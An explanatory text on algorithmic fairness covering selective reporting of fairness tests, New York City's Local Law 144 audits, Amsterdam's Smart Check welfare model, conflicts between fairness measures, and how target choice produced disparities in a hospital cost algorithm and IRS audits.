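Black, Gillis and Hall demonstrated the effect with mortgage applications from Boston. They trained four kinds of model to select men and women at equal rates, and did this ten times, each time with a new random split of the records into training and test sets. The table gives the gap between men and women in percentage points, first averaged over the ten splits and then for the split that most favoured logistic regression.

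| Kind of model | Average of ten divisions | One chosen division |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 10.6 | 12.8 |
| Logistic regression | 20.1 | 6.7 |
| Random forest | 9.5 | 10.9 |
| Support vector machine | 9.0 | 8.4 |

Logistic regression had by far the largest average gap of the four models, but a developer who reported only the chosen division could present it as the fairest. On a set of German credit records, its gap averaged 9.2 points but was 0.8 on one division. The German example is weaker evidence that a developer could pick the wrong model this way, because the four models' average gaps were only about a point apart.

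The result can also change when a model is used on a different population. In a second experiment, Black, Gillis and Hall trained and tested models on applications from the county that contains Boston, then applied them to a more rural area nearby. The random forest had the smallest gap in the Boston county, at 1.0 point, but its gap was 5.9 points in the more rural area, where the support vector machine did better. The gap for logistic regression rose from 8.7 to 30.6 points.

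Something similar may have happened at pymetrics, which trained its models on current employees and people in its database but used them on new applicants. Bommasani and colleagues could not check this, because they did not see how the company developed its models.

Searching for a model with a smaller disparity is still worthwhile. In experiments for *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024), researchers picked the model with the lowest disparity out of 100 and tested it on fresh data. The reduction held up in some cases but was not statistically significant in others. One of the 99 rejected models could also have a smaller disparity than the chosen one on the new data, so the paper cautions against penalising companies for having considered and rejected such a model. A company can avoid misleading anyone by reporting the disparity measured on data it did not use to choose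 the model.

Black, Gillis and Hall recommend that developers choose their fairness tests in advance, document every analysis, and let customers test the system on their own data. They point out that courts expect people who allege discrimination to show that a disparity did not result from chance or from how they measured it. In their view, a company that claims its model is fair should meet a similar standard.

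Organisations can also report results selectively after the tests are complete. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes organisations that publish the fairness measures a system passes and suppress those it fails. An audit's result also depends on which records it covers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that New York City's Local Law 144 allows an audit to leave out some historical data, such as particular periods, as long as the public summary discloses the choice.

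### How Local Law 144 has worked

Local Law 144 requires employers to publish their audits, but few appear to have done so. In autumn 2023, a few months after enforcement began, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024, *Null Compliance*). They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the software. The students spent at most 30 minutes on each employer, so they may have missed some. The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell University graduates and may not represent other parts of the job market.

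A missing report does not prove that an employer broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers judge for themselves whether they meet that test, and two companies with identical software can reach different answers. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders cannot tell an employer that is exempt from one that is ignoring the law.

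Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the posted reports were below 0.8. Hiring software may be that fair, but employers may also be withholding unfavorable audits. Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it, and people in the industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. One employer took down a report that contained two ratios below 0.8, though Wright and colleagues could not establish why.

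The law gives employers a reason to keep a bad result private. A fine of $1,500 a day would total $547,500 over a year, while a published disparity could serve as evidence in a far more expensive discrimination case. The choice of data in the reports may also have raised the ratios. Auditors omitted 20% of the ratios because the group made up less than 2% of the data, and most of the missing figures concerned Indigenous groups. Some employers posted the same report as their software vendor, so those figures did not describe their own applicants. The city's worked example for vendors also appears to merge data from different employers and positions, according to Bommasani and colleagues.

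DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 posted audits and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department relied on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and demonstrations of the software where appropriate.

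Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in 2026. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the department now has more money, more staff and a division for research and analytics, and automated decision-making is among its early priorities. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported in October that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. Stricter enforcement could lead more employers to post audits, but an employer could still comply by posting an audit that hides gaps between positions.

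### From a group figure to a cause

Even an accurate impact ratio does not show why a disparity exists. Suppose two employers each select 60% of men and 45% of women, giving both an impact ratio of 0.75. One uses a system that deducts points for career breaks, which more of its female applicants have taken. The other requires a licence that fewer of its female applicants hold. Removing the deduction could narrow the gap at the first employer but not at the second.

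To distinguish such cases, an auditor has to change an input or a rule and see whether the decisions change. The per-decision audit that Barach proposed in August 2026 does this by rescoring each applicant with the privileged group's characteristics. In one example from the US census records, the system rejected a woman with a score of 28.1. Her score rose by about 38 points to 66.3 when she was rescored, which was enough to pass. Barach's tool also estimated that her sex had lowered her original score by 9.8 points, her age by 7.2 and her race by 4.5. These estimates account for only 21.5 of the 38 points. They are less reliable than the total shift because they come from a simplified linear version of the system, while the shift comes from the system's own scores.

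An auditor can also use the method to estimate how much of a group disparity depends on the listed characteristics. In the census data, women's impact ratio was 0.08. Correcting every flagged decision raised it to 0.45, which still fails the four-fifths rule. Barach attributed the remaining disparity to education, working hours and other features that differ between groups but that he had classed as legitimate qualifications. Whether working hours are a legitimate qualification is a judgement about the job, which the audit does not test.

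The method measures how a system uses the information it receives. It does not estimate what a woman's education or working hours would have been if she were a man. The auditor must also be able to submit altered applications to the system, which a vendor may not allow. Barach tested the method only on models trained for the study, and gave those models protected characteristics directly. The pymetrics models received only measurements of how people played games, so an auditor would first have to work out which of those measurements were proxies for race.

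## What happens when one fairness measure passes and another fails?

When fairness measures disagree about a system, the organisation using it has to decide which to act on, and different choices can favour different groups. Amsterdam faced this problem with Smart Check, a machine learning model that selected welfare applications for investigation. On one measure the first version was worse for Dutch applicants, and on three others it was worse for applicants without Dutch nationality. The city corrected the model on its chosen measure, tried it on real applications in 2023, and shelved it after the gaps reversed.

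### What the city wanted from Smart Check

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application and can pass it to investigators, who may request bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home. Investigations can delay payments, and more than half find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first check. It wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of investigations, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. Officials projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

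The model used 15 features, including an applicant's previous benefits, total assets and number of registered addresses. Its designers left out gender and nationality, and avoided postcodes because they can stand in for ethnicity. They also removed age after objections from the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates. The model was trained to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy", using labels from 3,400 past investigations. The system flagged any application that scored above 0.56. A member of staff then checked whether the application needed investigating, and other staff investigated and made the final decision, according to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*.

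To measure fairness, Amsterdam chose the false positive share, which is the number of wrongly flagged people in a group divided by everyone in the group. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, a Lighthouse Reports investigation based on the city's code and documents, explains that officials wanted each group to bear an equal share of the harm from unjustified investigations. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it focused on the model's efficiency and neglected its overall effect on vulnerable groups.

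The City of Amsterdam had chosen a different measure, the false positive rate, for an earlier model that prioritised reports of illegal holiday rentals, also because investigations are a burden. The false positive rate is calculated only among people who have done nothing wrong, whereas the false positive share also depends on how many such people each group contains.

### The first model's figures

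In May 2022 the city ran the model on applications from the previous year. Staff re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the first model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Group worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate (share flagged) | 34.58% | 53.04% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% | Non-Dutch |
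| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% | Dutch |

Among applicants whose applications did not need investigating, those who were not Dutch were 70% more likely to be flagged. But flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong, so an auditor who calculated only the false discovery rate (the share of flags that are wrong) would have concluded that the model disadvantaged Dutch applicants.

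The figures also give each group's base rate, which here is the share of applicants whose applications were investigation-worthy. Both measures count the same wrong flags, so dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the proportion of the group who should not have been flagged. For Dutch applicants this is 13.70 ÷ 25.86, or 53%, so their base rate is about 47%. For non-Dutch applicants it is 17.68 ÷ 43.88, or 40%, so their base rate is about 60%.

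Those rates make it possible to reconstruct what happened to every 1,000 applicants in each group:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation-worthy, flagged | 209 | 354 |
| Investigation-worthy, not flagged | 261 | 243 |
| Not investigation-worthy, flagged | 137 | 177 |
| Not investigation-worthy, not flagged | 393 | 226 |

For every 1,000 applicants in each group, the model flagged 40 more innocent people among non-Dutch applicants than among Dutch applicants, although the non-Dutch group had fewer innocent people. It also correctly flagged 145 more people in the non-Dutch group, so a smaller share of that group's flags were wrong.

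These base rates are far higher than the share of beneficiaries whom caseworkers flagged in their ordinary work, which was about 7%. The Participation Council put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3%, though an application can need investigating without being fraudulent. The base rates are useful for comparing the measures, but they are a poor guide to how many of Amsterdam's welfare applicants make mistakes.

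### How a difference in base rates separates the measures

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, linked the error measures in a single equation. Let p be a group's base rate, TPR its true positive rate (the share of true cases that the system flags), FPR its false positive rate and FDR its false discovery rate. The derivation takes three steps:

1. The system correctly flags p × TPR of the whole group.
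2. For each correct flag there are FDR ÷ (1 − FDR) wrong ones, so the wrongly flagged make up p × TPR × FDR ÷ (1 − FDR) of the group.
3. People who are not true cases make up 1 − p of the group. Dividing the wrongly flagged by 1 − p gives the false positive rate.

The result is:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × FDR/(1 − FDR) × TPR

With the Amsterdam figures, the equation gives:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
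| p/(1 − p) | 0.888 | 1.482 |
| FDR/(1 − FDR) | 0.656 | 0.500 |
| TPR | 0.444 | 0.592 |
| Product of the three | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The products must match the published false positive rates, and they do, because the equation follows from the definitions and the base rates came from the same figures. The match therefore shows only that the published numbers are consistent. The table is more useful for showing where the gap comes from. The difference in base rates alone would make the non-Dutch false positive rate 1.67 times the Dutch one. The non-Dutch group's lower false discovery rate reduces that ratio by about a quarter, and its higher true positive rate then raises it by a third, leaving it at 1.70.

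Chouldechova derived the equation during a dispute over COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants on how likely they are to reoffend. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) examined the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had labelled Black defendants high-risk at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups.

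Both findings were correct. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. With these base rates, if the false discovery and true positive rates had been the same for both groups, the false positive rate would have been 1.63 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. Chouldechova found that the error gap persisted at the higher threshold that some critics of the investigation preferred.

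A score can pass one fairness measure and fail another even if its predicted probabilities are equally accurate for both groups. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with a perfectly calibrated score and base rates of 50% and 30% in two groups. With a threshold of 0.5 for everyone, the false discovery rates are fairly close, at 27% and 32%. But the false positive rate is 26.7% in the first group and 9.3% in the second. The system also misses 28% of true cases in the first group and 53% in the second.

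### Which measures cannot be equal together

If two groups have different base rates, some combinations of measures cannot be equal. For yes-or-no decisions such as Smart Check's flags, the definitions imply these limits:

- The false discovery rate, false positive rate and true positive rate cannot all be equal, unless every flag is right or every flag is wrong. Any two of them can be.
- The selection rate, false positive rate and true positive rate cannot all be equal, unless the system flags true cases no more often than other people.
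- The false positive share and the false positive rate cannot both be equal, unless the system flags nobody wrongly.

The last of these limits applied to Amsterdam's two projects. With base rates of 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants, equal false positive shares would still leave an innocent non-Dutch applicant about 1.3 times as likely to be flagged as an innocent Dutch one. Smart Check could therefore pass the city's chosen measure only by failing the one the city had used for holiday rentals.

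The limits are stricter for scores. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, consider three standards:

- Scores have the same distribution in both groups.
- Scores have the same distribution in both groups among people with the same outcome.
- A given score means the same in both groups, so that equal shares of the people who receive it are true cases.

When base rates differ, a score that helps predict the outcome can meet two of these standards only if its predictions are perfect, in which case it meets the second and third. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a related result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Unless base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, a score calibrated within each group cannot also give the groups the same average score among people who have the outcome and the same average score among people who don't.

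Press accounts of Smart Check overstated these results. Lighthouse Reports wrote that when base rates differ, reducing the gap in false positive rates "will invariably result in greater bias" on the false discovery rate, the selection rate or both. Pulitzer Center published a similar claim, that a system built to be fair by one standard will inevitably violate others. The theorems rule out exact equality on particular combinations of measures, but they do not imply that narrowing one gap must widen another.

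A counterexample is easy to build from the first model's own figures. Suppose the city had picked 41% of the flagged non-Dutch applicants at random and cancelled their flags:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch before | Non-Dutch after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 34.6% | 53.0% | 31.3% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% | 10.4% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| False discovery rate | 39.6% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
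| True positive rate | 44.4% | 59.2% | 34.9% |

The gap in false positive rates disappears, the gap in false discovery rates stays the same, and the other three gaps shrink. This would have been a poor policy, because the city would have missed more incorrect applications and treated people differently because of their nationality. But it shows that closing one gap does not always widen another.

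Small gaps on several measures are also easier to achieve than exact equality. Bell, Bynum and Drushchak (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, show mathematically that a large set of models can satisfy seemingly incompatible measures if slight differences are allowed. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites tests on 18 real-world datasets in which many models came close to meeting several conflicting standards at once. But Smola and Smola found that the more base rates differ between groups, the more fairness a developer must give up to keep the same predictive power.

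The same paper helps explain why leaving out nationality and postcodes did not remove the gap. Other information, such as assets and past benefits, can still differ between groups. Smola and Smola prove that when base rates differ, features that carry no information about group membership, either overall or among people with the same outcome, cannot predict the outcome at all.

### Reweighting the training data

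On the city's chosen measure, the first model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before introducing a model. Unlike the model's mistakes, the caseworkers' mistakes more often affected women and Dutch nationals.

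The city tried to correct the model by reweighting, a technique that makes some training records count for more than others. Suppose the training data contain 100 people with a Western nationality, 40 of them labelled investigation-worthy, and 100 with a non-Western nationality, 60 of them labelled investigation-worthy. In a common version of the technique, engineers choose weights that bring both groups to the overall rate of 50%:

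| | Western | Non-Western |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of each investigation-worthy record | 50 ÷ 40 = 1.25 | 50 ÷ 60 = 0.83 |
| Weight of each other record | 50 ÷ 60 = 0.83 | 50 ÷ 40 = 1.25 |

Reweighting leaves the records unchanged but increases the training penalty for missing a Western applicant who needed investigating and for flagging a non-Western applicant who did not. Nationality therefore no longer predicts who needed investigating in the weighted data, so the model gains less from using features that stand in for it. Amsterdam adjusted its weights in these directions.

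In the next test, the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants were almost the same. The team also measured a 20% improvement in accuracy over caseworkers, and decided to continue based on these results. But the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants had grown substantially. The city had corrected only for nationality, so men remained as likely as before to be wrongly flagged. Innocent full-time parents were already more likely to be flagged than other innocent applicants, and reweighting widened that gap. A city spokesperson later said the city's bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children.

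Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned officials in a letter that a model corrected for migration background could still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes. Adding more checks would not fully solve this problem. Smola and Smola prove that a system can pass any finite list of fairness measures and still fail another if the groups' data differ.

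Reweighting changes the base rates in the training data but not among the applicants. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes a similar problem in hiring. Sariola and colleagues resampled hiring data to equalise the base rates, and standard measures then appeared to show parity. When they used data from an audit study instead, a disparity of about 10% remained.

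### The 2023 pilot

The city then piloted Smart Check on nearly 1,600 live applications, starting in April 2023 according to city sources, or in June according to Lighthouse Reports. The model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, a reversal of both gaps from the first test. It also increased the number of investigations, which it was supposed to reduce, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating.

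The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favourable account. It reports that in the final evaluation the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The available figures do not resolve this conflict. Lighthouse Reports relied on totals that the city calculated for it, because privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records. When the city reran its analysis, it could not reproduce the original split between training and test data, and its figures for the reweighted model differed somewhat from those in its bias report.

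Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for social affairs in the city government, ended the pilot in late November 2023. He later told the council it would have been very hard to justify a pilot in which the algorithm showed "enormous bias". Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not rule out that the model was discriminating. He and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to test and refine it. The council backed Groot Wassink's decision the following April. By then the project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from the consulting firm Deloitte.

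Applications went back to the caseworkers, whose mistakes had also disproportionately affected women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, criticised the decision for this reason. By June 2025, the city had postponed a promised report on bias among its caseworkers several times. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agreed that the old process was discriminatory but had opposed the model from the start.

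### Data and decisions in Amsterdam

The training data are one plausible source of the first model's disparity. The labels recorded city staff's judgements, and the city admitted that staff could interpret "investigation-worthy" subjectively. If they had applied that label too readily to non-Dutch people, the model would have reproduced the mistake. But the caseworkers the city tested wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often, so the first model was not simply copying their pattern of errors.

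Label errors could also have distorted the audit. If staff were wrong about one in ten of the flags they confirmed on non-Dutch applicants, the actual false discovery rate for that group would be 40% instead of 33%. That would nearly close the gap on the only measure where Dutch applicants were worse off.

The mix of training records was another problem. The city chose to train the model on past investigations, so more than half of the records were investigation-worthy. The city's own guide, *The Fairness Handbook* (openresearch.amsterdam, 2022), advises developers to train on a population that resembles the one the model will assess.

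This mismatch makes the threshold of 0.56 misleading. Suppose half the training records were investigation-worthy but only 7% of incoming applications are, and the two populations are otherwise alike. An application that scores 0.56 then has only about a 9% chance of needing investigation:

1. In the training data, a score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56 to 0.44, or 1.27.
2. The odds for an average application fall from 1 in the training data to 0.07 ÷ 0.93, or 0.075, among incoming applications.
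3. The corrected odds are 1.27 × 0.075, or about 0.096, which corresponds to a probability of about 9%.

The 7% is the share that caseworkers flagged and may not be the true rate, but the calculation shows how such a threshold could produce far too many investigations. Lighthouse Reports concluded that the pilot's threshold was probably too low and that the city could easily have fixed this by raising it. A low threshold explains the extra flags better than it explains why they fell on different groups.

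Reweighting provides the clearest evidence that decisions mattered. The city kept the same records but changed how much each one counted, which nearly eliminated the gap by nationality. Correcting for nationality alone left the gap between men and women in place and coincided with a wider gap for parents.

Nobody has established why the gaps reversed in the pilot. Reweighting may have overcorrected for nationality when the city used the model on new applicants. That explains the reversal for sex less well, because the city did not correct for sex and men were still worse off after reweighting. The applicants may have changed between the tests, or staff may have judged flagged applications differently once their decisions had consequences.

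Chance could also account for some of the reversal. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a relative gap of 22%, z would be about 1.4, below the usual cutoff of 1.96 for ruling out chance. If it wrongly flagged 20% and 24.4%, the relative gap would be the same, but z would be about 2.1.

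## How does the choice of what to predict create a disparity?

Organisations can rarely observe what they care about, such as a patient's need for care or a taxpayer's honesty, so they train models to predict a stand-in. If the stand-in matches the real aim more closely for one group than for another, the model can disadvantage a group even when it predicts the stand-in accurately. For instance, Amsterdam wanted to find incorrect welfare applications, but its Smart Check model predicted which applications staff would consider worth investigating.

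### Construct validity

Social scientists call something that nobody can measure directly, such as socioeconomic status, a "construct." A researcher can use income as a stand-in for status, but a wealthy artist who earns little will rank too low. Construct validity is how well a stand-in captures the construct and how useful its results are.

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that many of the harms blamed on computer systems come from a mismatch between a construct and its stand-in. Computer scientists usually test whether a model can predict its target on new records, and a model can pass that test with the wrong target. Jacobs and Wallach adapt a series of checks from the social sciences, including these four:

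| Check | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Content validity | Does the stand-in cover the construct and nothing else? | COMPAS counts a new arrest as reoffending, which includes false arrests and misses crimes that lead to no arrest |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with sound measures of the same construct? | A teacher with excellent reviews received a low score from a system based on pupils' test results |
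| Discriminant validity | Does it also pick up something else? | The cost of a patient's care depends on access to doctors as well as on illness |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that were not used to build it? | Patients with the same predicted cost should be about equally ill |

Agreement between two stand-ins is weak evidence that either measures what it is meant to if they share a flaw. COMPAS scores would probably agree with the scores of other programs that count arrests, but that agreement would not show that any of them measures crime.

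### From a business problem to a target

Managers usually describe business problems loosely. An employer may want personable sales staff, for example, but personality is hard to measure and sales figures are easy to monitor. Hiring good staff then becomes a matter of predicting each applicant's sales.

In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) studied how a company's data science team chose what to predict in a car-loan project, based on six months of fieldwork with the team. They found that the people involved negotiated the target and kept adjusting it, but rarely with explicit attention to ethics. In their account, the data and methods available shape the question as much as the organisation's goals do.

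Passi and Barocas describe three ways in which a target can cause a disparate impact:

- The groups may differ on the target itself. An employer may be able to defend such a target, but the disparity is avoidable if another target would serve the business as well with a smaller gap.
- The records of the target may be less accurate for some groups, as when arrests stand in for crime.
- The target may be harder to predict for some groups from the features available.

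A target can also fit the organisation's aim exactly and still cause a disparity, because the aim itself favours one group. Some US universities predict how large a discount would persuade each applicant to enrol. Suppose tuition is $20,000 a year. The university can give one poor student a full scholarship, or use the same money to offer $5,000 a year each to four wealthier students who would otherwise go elsewhere. Each wealthier student pays the remaining $15,000 a year, so together they bring in $240,000 over four years. According to research that Passi and Barocas cite, this practice has shifted financial support towards wealthier applicants and away from equally qualified poorer ones. More accurate predictions would not help the poorer applicants.

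### The hospital cost algorithm

The best-known example of a poorly chosen target comes from US health care. Many health systems give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. This help is expensive, so they use algorithms to find the patients who would benefit most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the most widely used of these algorithms in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*.

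The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year. Patients with scores in the top 3% qualified for the programme automatically. The health system asked doctors to consider enrolling other patients who scored above the 55th percentile. The researchers obtained the scores, costs and medical records of 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. This let them compare each patient's score with their later costs and how ill they were.

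At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Blood pressure readings and laboratory tests also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Although the score was badly calibrated for illness, it was well calibrated for cost, and Black and white patients with the same score had similar costs. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

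The two results differ because hospitals and doctors spent less on Black patients who were equally ill. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers to care, such as transport, childcare, mistrust of the health system and doctors' attitudes.

Suppose each chronic condition adds $3,000 a year to a white patient's costs and $2,400 to a Black patient's. A Black patient with five conditions and a white patient with four would both cost $12,000, so a model that predicted cost perfectly would give them the same score.

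An audit of selection rates would have missed the problem, which was that the algorithm selected too few Black patients relative to how ill they were. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold, which means that the algorithm selected them at a higher rate (about 4.5%) than white patients (about 2.8%).

To estimate how many Black patients the algorithm had passed over, the researchers simulated replacing white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which no algorithm could know in advance. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) is therefore wrong to present 46.5% as the result of replacing cost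 with a better target.

The researchers tested new targets separately. They trained three models in the same way on two-thirds of the hospital's records, leaving out race and changing only the target, and tested them on the remaining third. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%:

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of patients |
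|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share of patients, so the choice of target contributed to the disparity.

Total cost seemed a reasonable choice because the programme was partly intended to save money. But such programmes save money mainly by preventing emergency visits and hospital stays, the "avoidable" costs in the table, and they increase spending on primary care. The patients selected by the chronic-conditions model had almost as much avoidable cost as those selected by the total-cost model, so a hospital that switched to predicting chronic conditions would have lost little of the saving it wanted.

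Doctors corrected only a small part of the disparity. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that enrolled patients at random within each score band.

### The developer's response

Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the algorithm's developer after finishing their analysis. The developer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients nationwide and found the same problem. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores.

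The researchers and the developer then tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and left the rest of the model unchanged. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. In 2019 they planned to build improved health measures into a future version of the product.

Later researchers have used the case to look for ways to catch a poor target early. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested a method called AEquity on 1,024 patients (about 3% of the available data), half of them Black and half white. The sample was enough to identify which of the three targets in the table would produce the least bias. A developer could therefore run this check before training a full model, but someone would still have to think of the alternative targets.

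### Is a poor target just bad data?

In the hospital case, the cost records were accurate, and the same records contained the diagnoses needed for a better target. The developer could therefore reduce the disparity by changing the target, without correcting or collecting any data. The case can still look like an example of bad data because the target becomes a column in the training records, and Obermeyer and colleagues themselves describe the remedy as changing the data they feed the algorithm.

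*More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2022) separates two problems that "bad data" can refer to. In a "construct gap", the label records the wrong thing, as cost did in the hospital algorithm. In measurement bias, the label records the right thing but less accurately for some groups, as when a blood oxygen monitor works less well on darker skin.

Measurement bias and bias from the choice of target have different remedies. An engineer can reduce measurement bias with a better instrument, but measuring costs more accurately would still leave the model predicting costs. In simulations and tests on real data, Li and colleagues found that collecting more examples with biased labels could make a model's bias worse.

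They also point out that whether a label is biased depends on the model's purpose. Predicting costs suits an insurer setting next year's budget, but not a hospital trying to find its sickest patients, even if both have the same records. Ragnedda and Ruiu conclude that an audit should establish who chose the objective and what alternatives they considered.

Unequal care and the choice of target together caused the disparity, though the developer controlled only the target. If Black patients had received as much care as equally ill white patients, cost would have been a fairer stand-in for illness.

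### The tax audit study

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not record taxpayers' race or use it to select people for audit. Treasury economists and a team at Stanford analysed about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits for 2014, according to Stanford HAI's *IRS Disproportionately Audits Black Taxpayers*. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025) found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

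The range reflects the difficulty of estimating race. The researchers estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black by adding first names to the surname-and-address method that lenders use. They calculated the disparity in two ways. When they counted each person partly in each group, the audit rates were 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others, a ratio of 2.9. When they fitted a straight line relating the estimated probability to the audit rate, the ratio was 4.7. They checked both methods against about 2.5 million taxpayers matched to North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race. The first method appeared to understate the disparity and the second to overstate it.

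Most of the disparity arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment for low- and middle-income workers that is larger for those with children. By the first method, the IRS audited 3.00% of Black claimants and 1.04% of other claimants. Elzayn and colleagues found that the IRS audited Black claimants more often even among people who had underreported similar amounts of tax.

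The IRS keeps its selection rules confidential, but public documents describe its main programme for auditing Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) claimants as a search for overclaimed credits. Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits* gives two reasons for the attention to this credit. The improper payment rate rose from 24% in 2020 to 32% in 2022, and an average audit of a claimant takes only five hours to close.

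Overclaimed credits are only one way of paying too little tax. To find out whether the focus on them mattered, the researchers turned to audits of randomly selected taxpayers, in which examiners had checked almost every line of the return. They trained one model to predict overclaimed credits in dollars and another to predict all underreported tax in dollars. They also calculated whom the IRS would audit if it knew the true amounts. Each simulation audited the same share of claimants as the IRS had:

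| Basis for selection | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS practice | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Overclaimed credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Overclaimed credits, true amounts | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| All underreported tax, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| All underreported tax, true amounts | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The model that predicted overclaimed credits came close to reproducing the actual disparity. Changing the target to all underreported tax reversed it.

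The reversal happened because the groups tended to make different errors. Examiners found that about 27% of Black claimants and 16% of others had claimed a child or other dependant who did not qualify. Family structure may explain part of this difference, because an unmarried person cannot claim a partner's child even if they help support the child. Such mistakes lead to large overclaims of credits, but each one is limited by the size of the credit, which was at most $6,143 in 2014. The largest sums of unpaid tax came from people who had hidden so much business income that they appeared to qualify for the credit, and these people were disproportionately not Black.

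The choice of target explains only part of the disparity. The gap would be 1.08 percentage points with the true amounts of overclaimed credits, but it was 1.75 points with the predicted amounts because the model's errors also fell more heavily on Black claimants. One possible reason is that the IRS uses birth certificates to check whether a claimant is related to a child. The father's details were missing for 54% of the children claimed by Black taxpayers and 37% of those claimed by others, which makes it harder to confirm Black fathers' claims.

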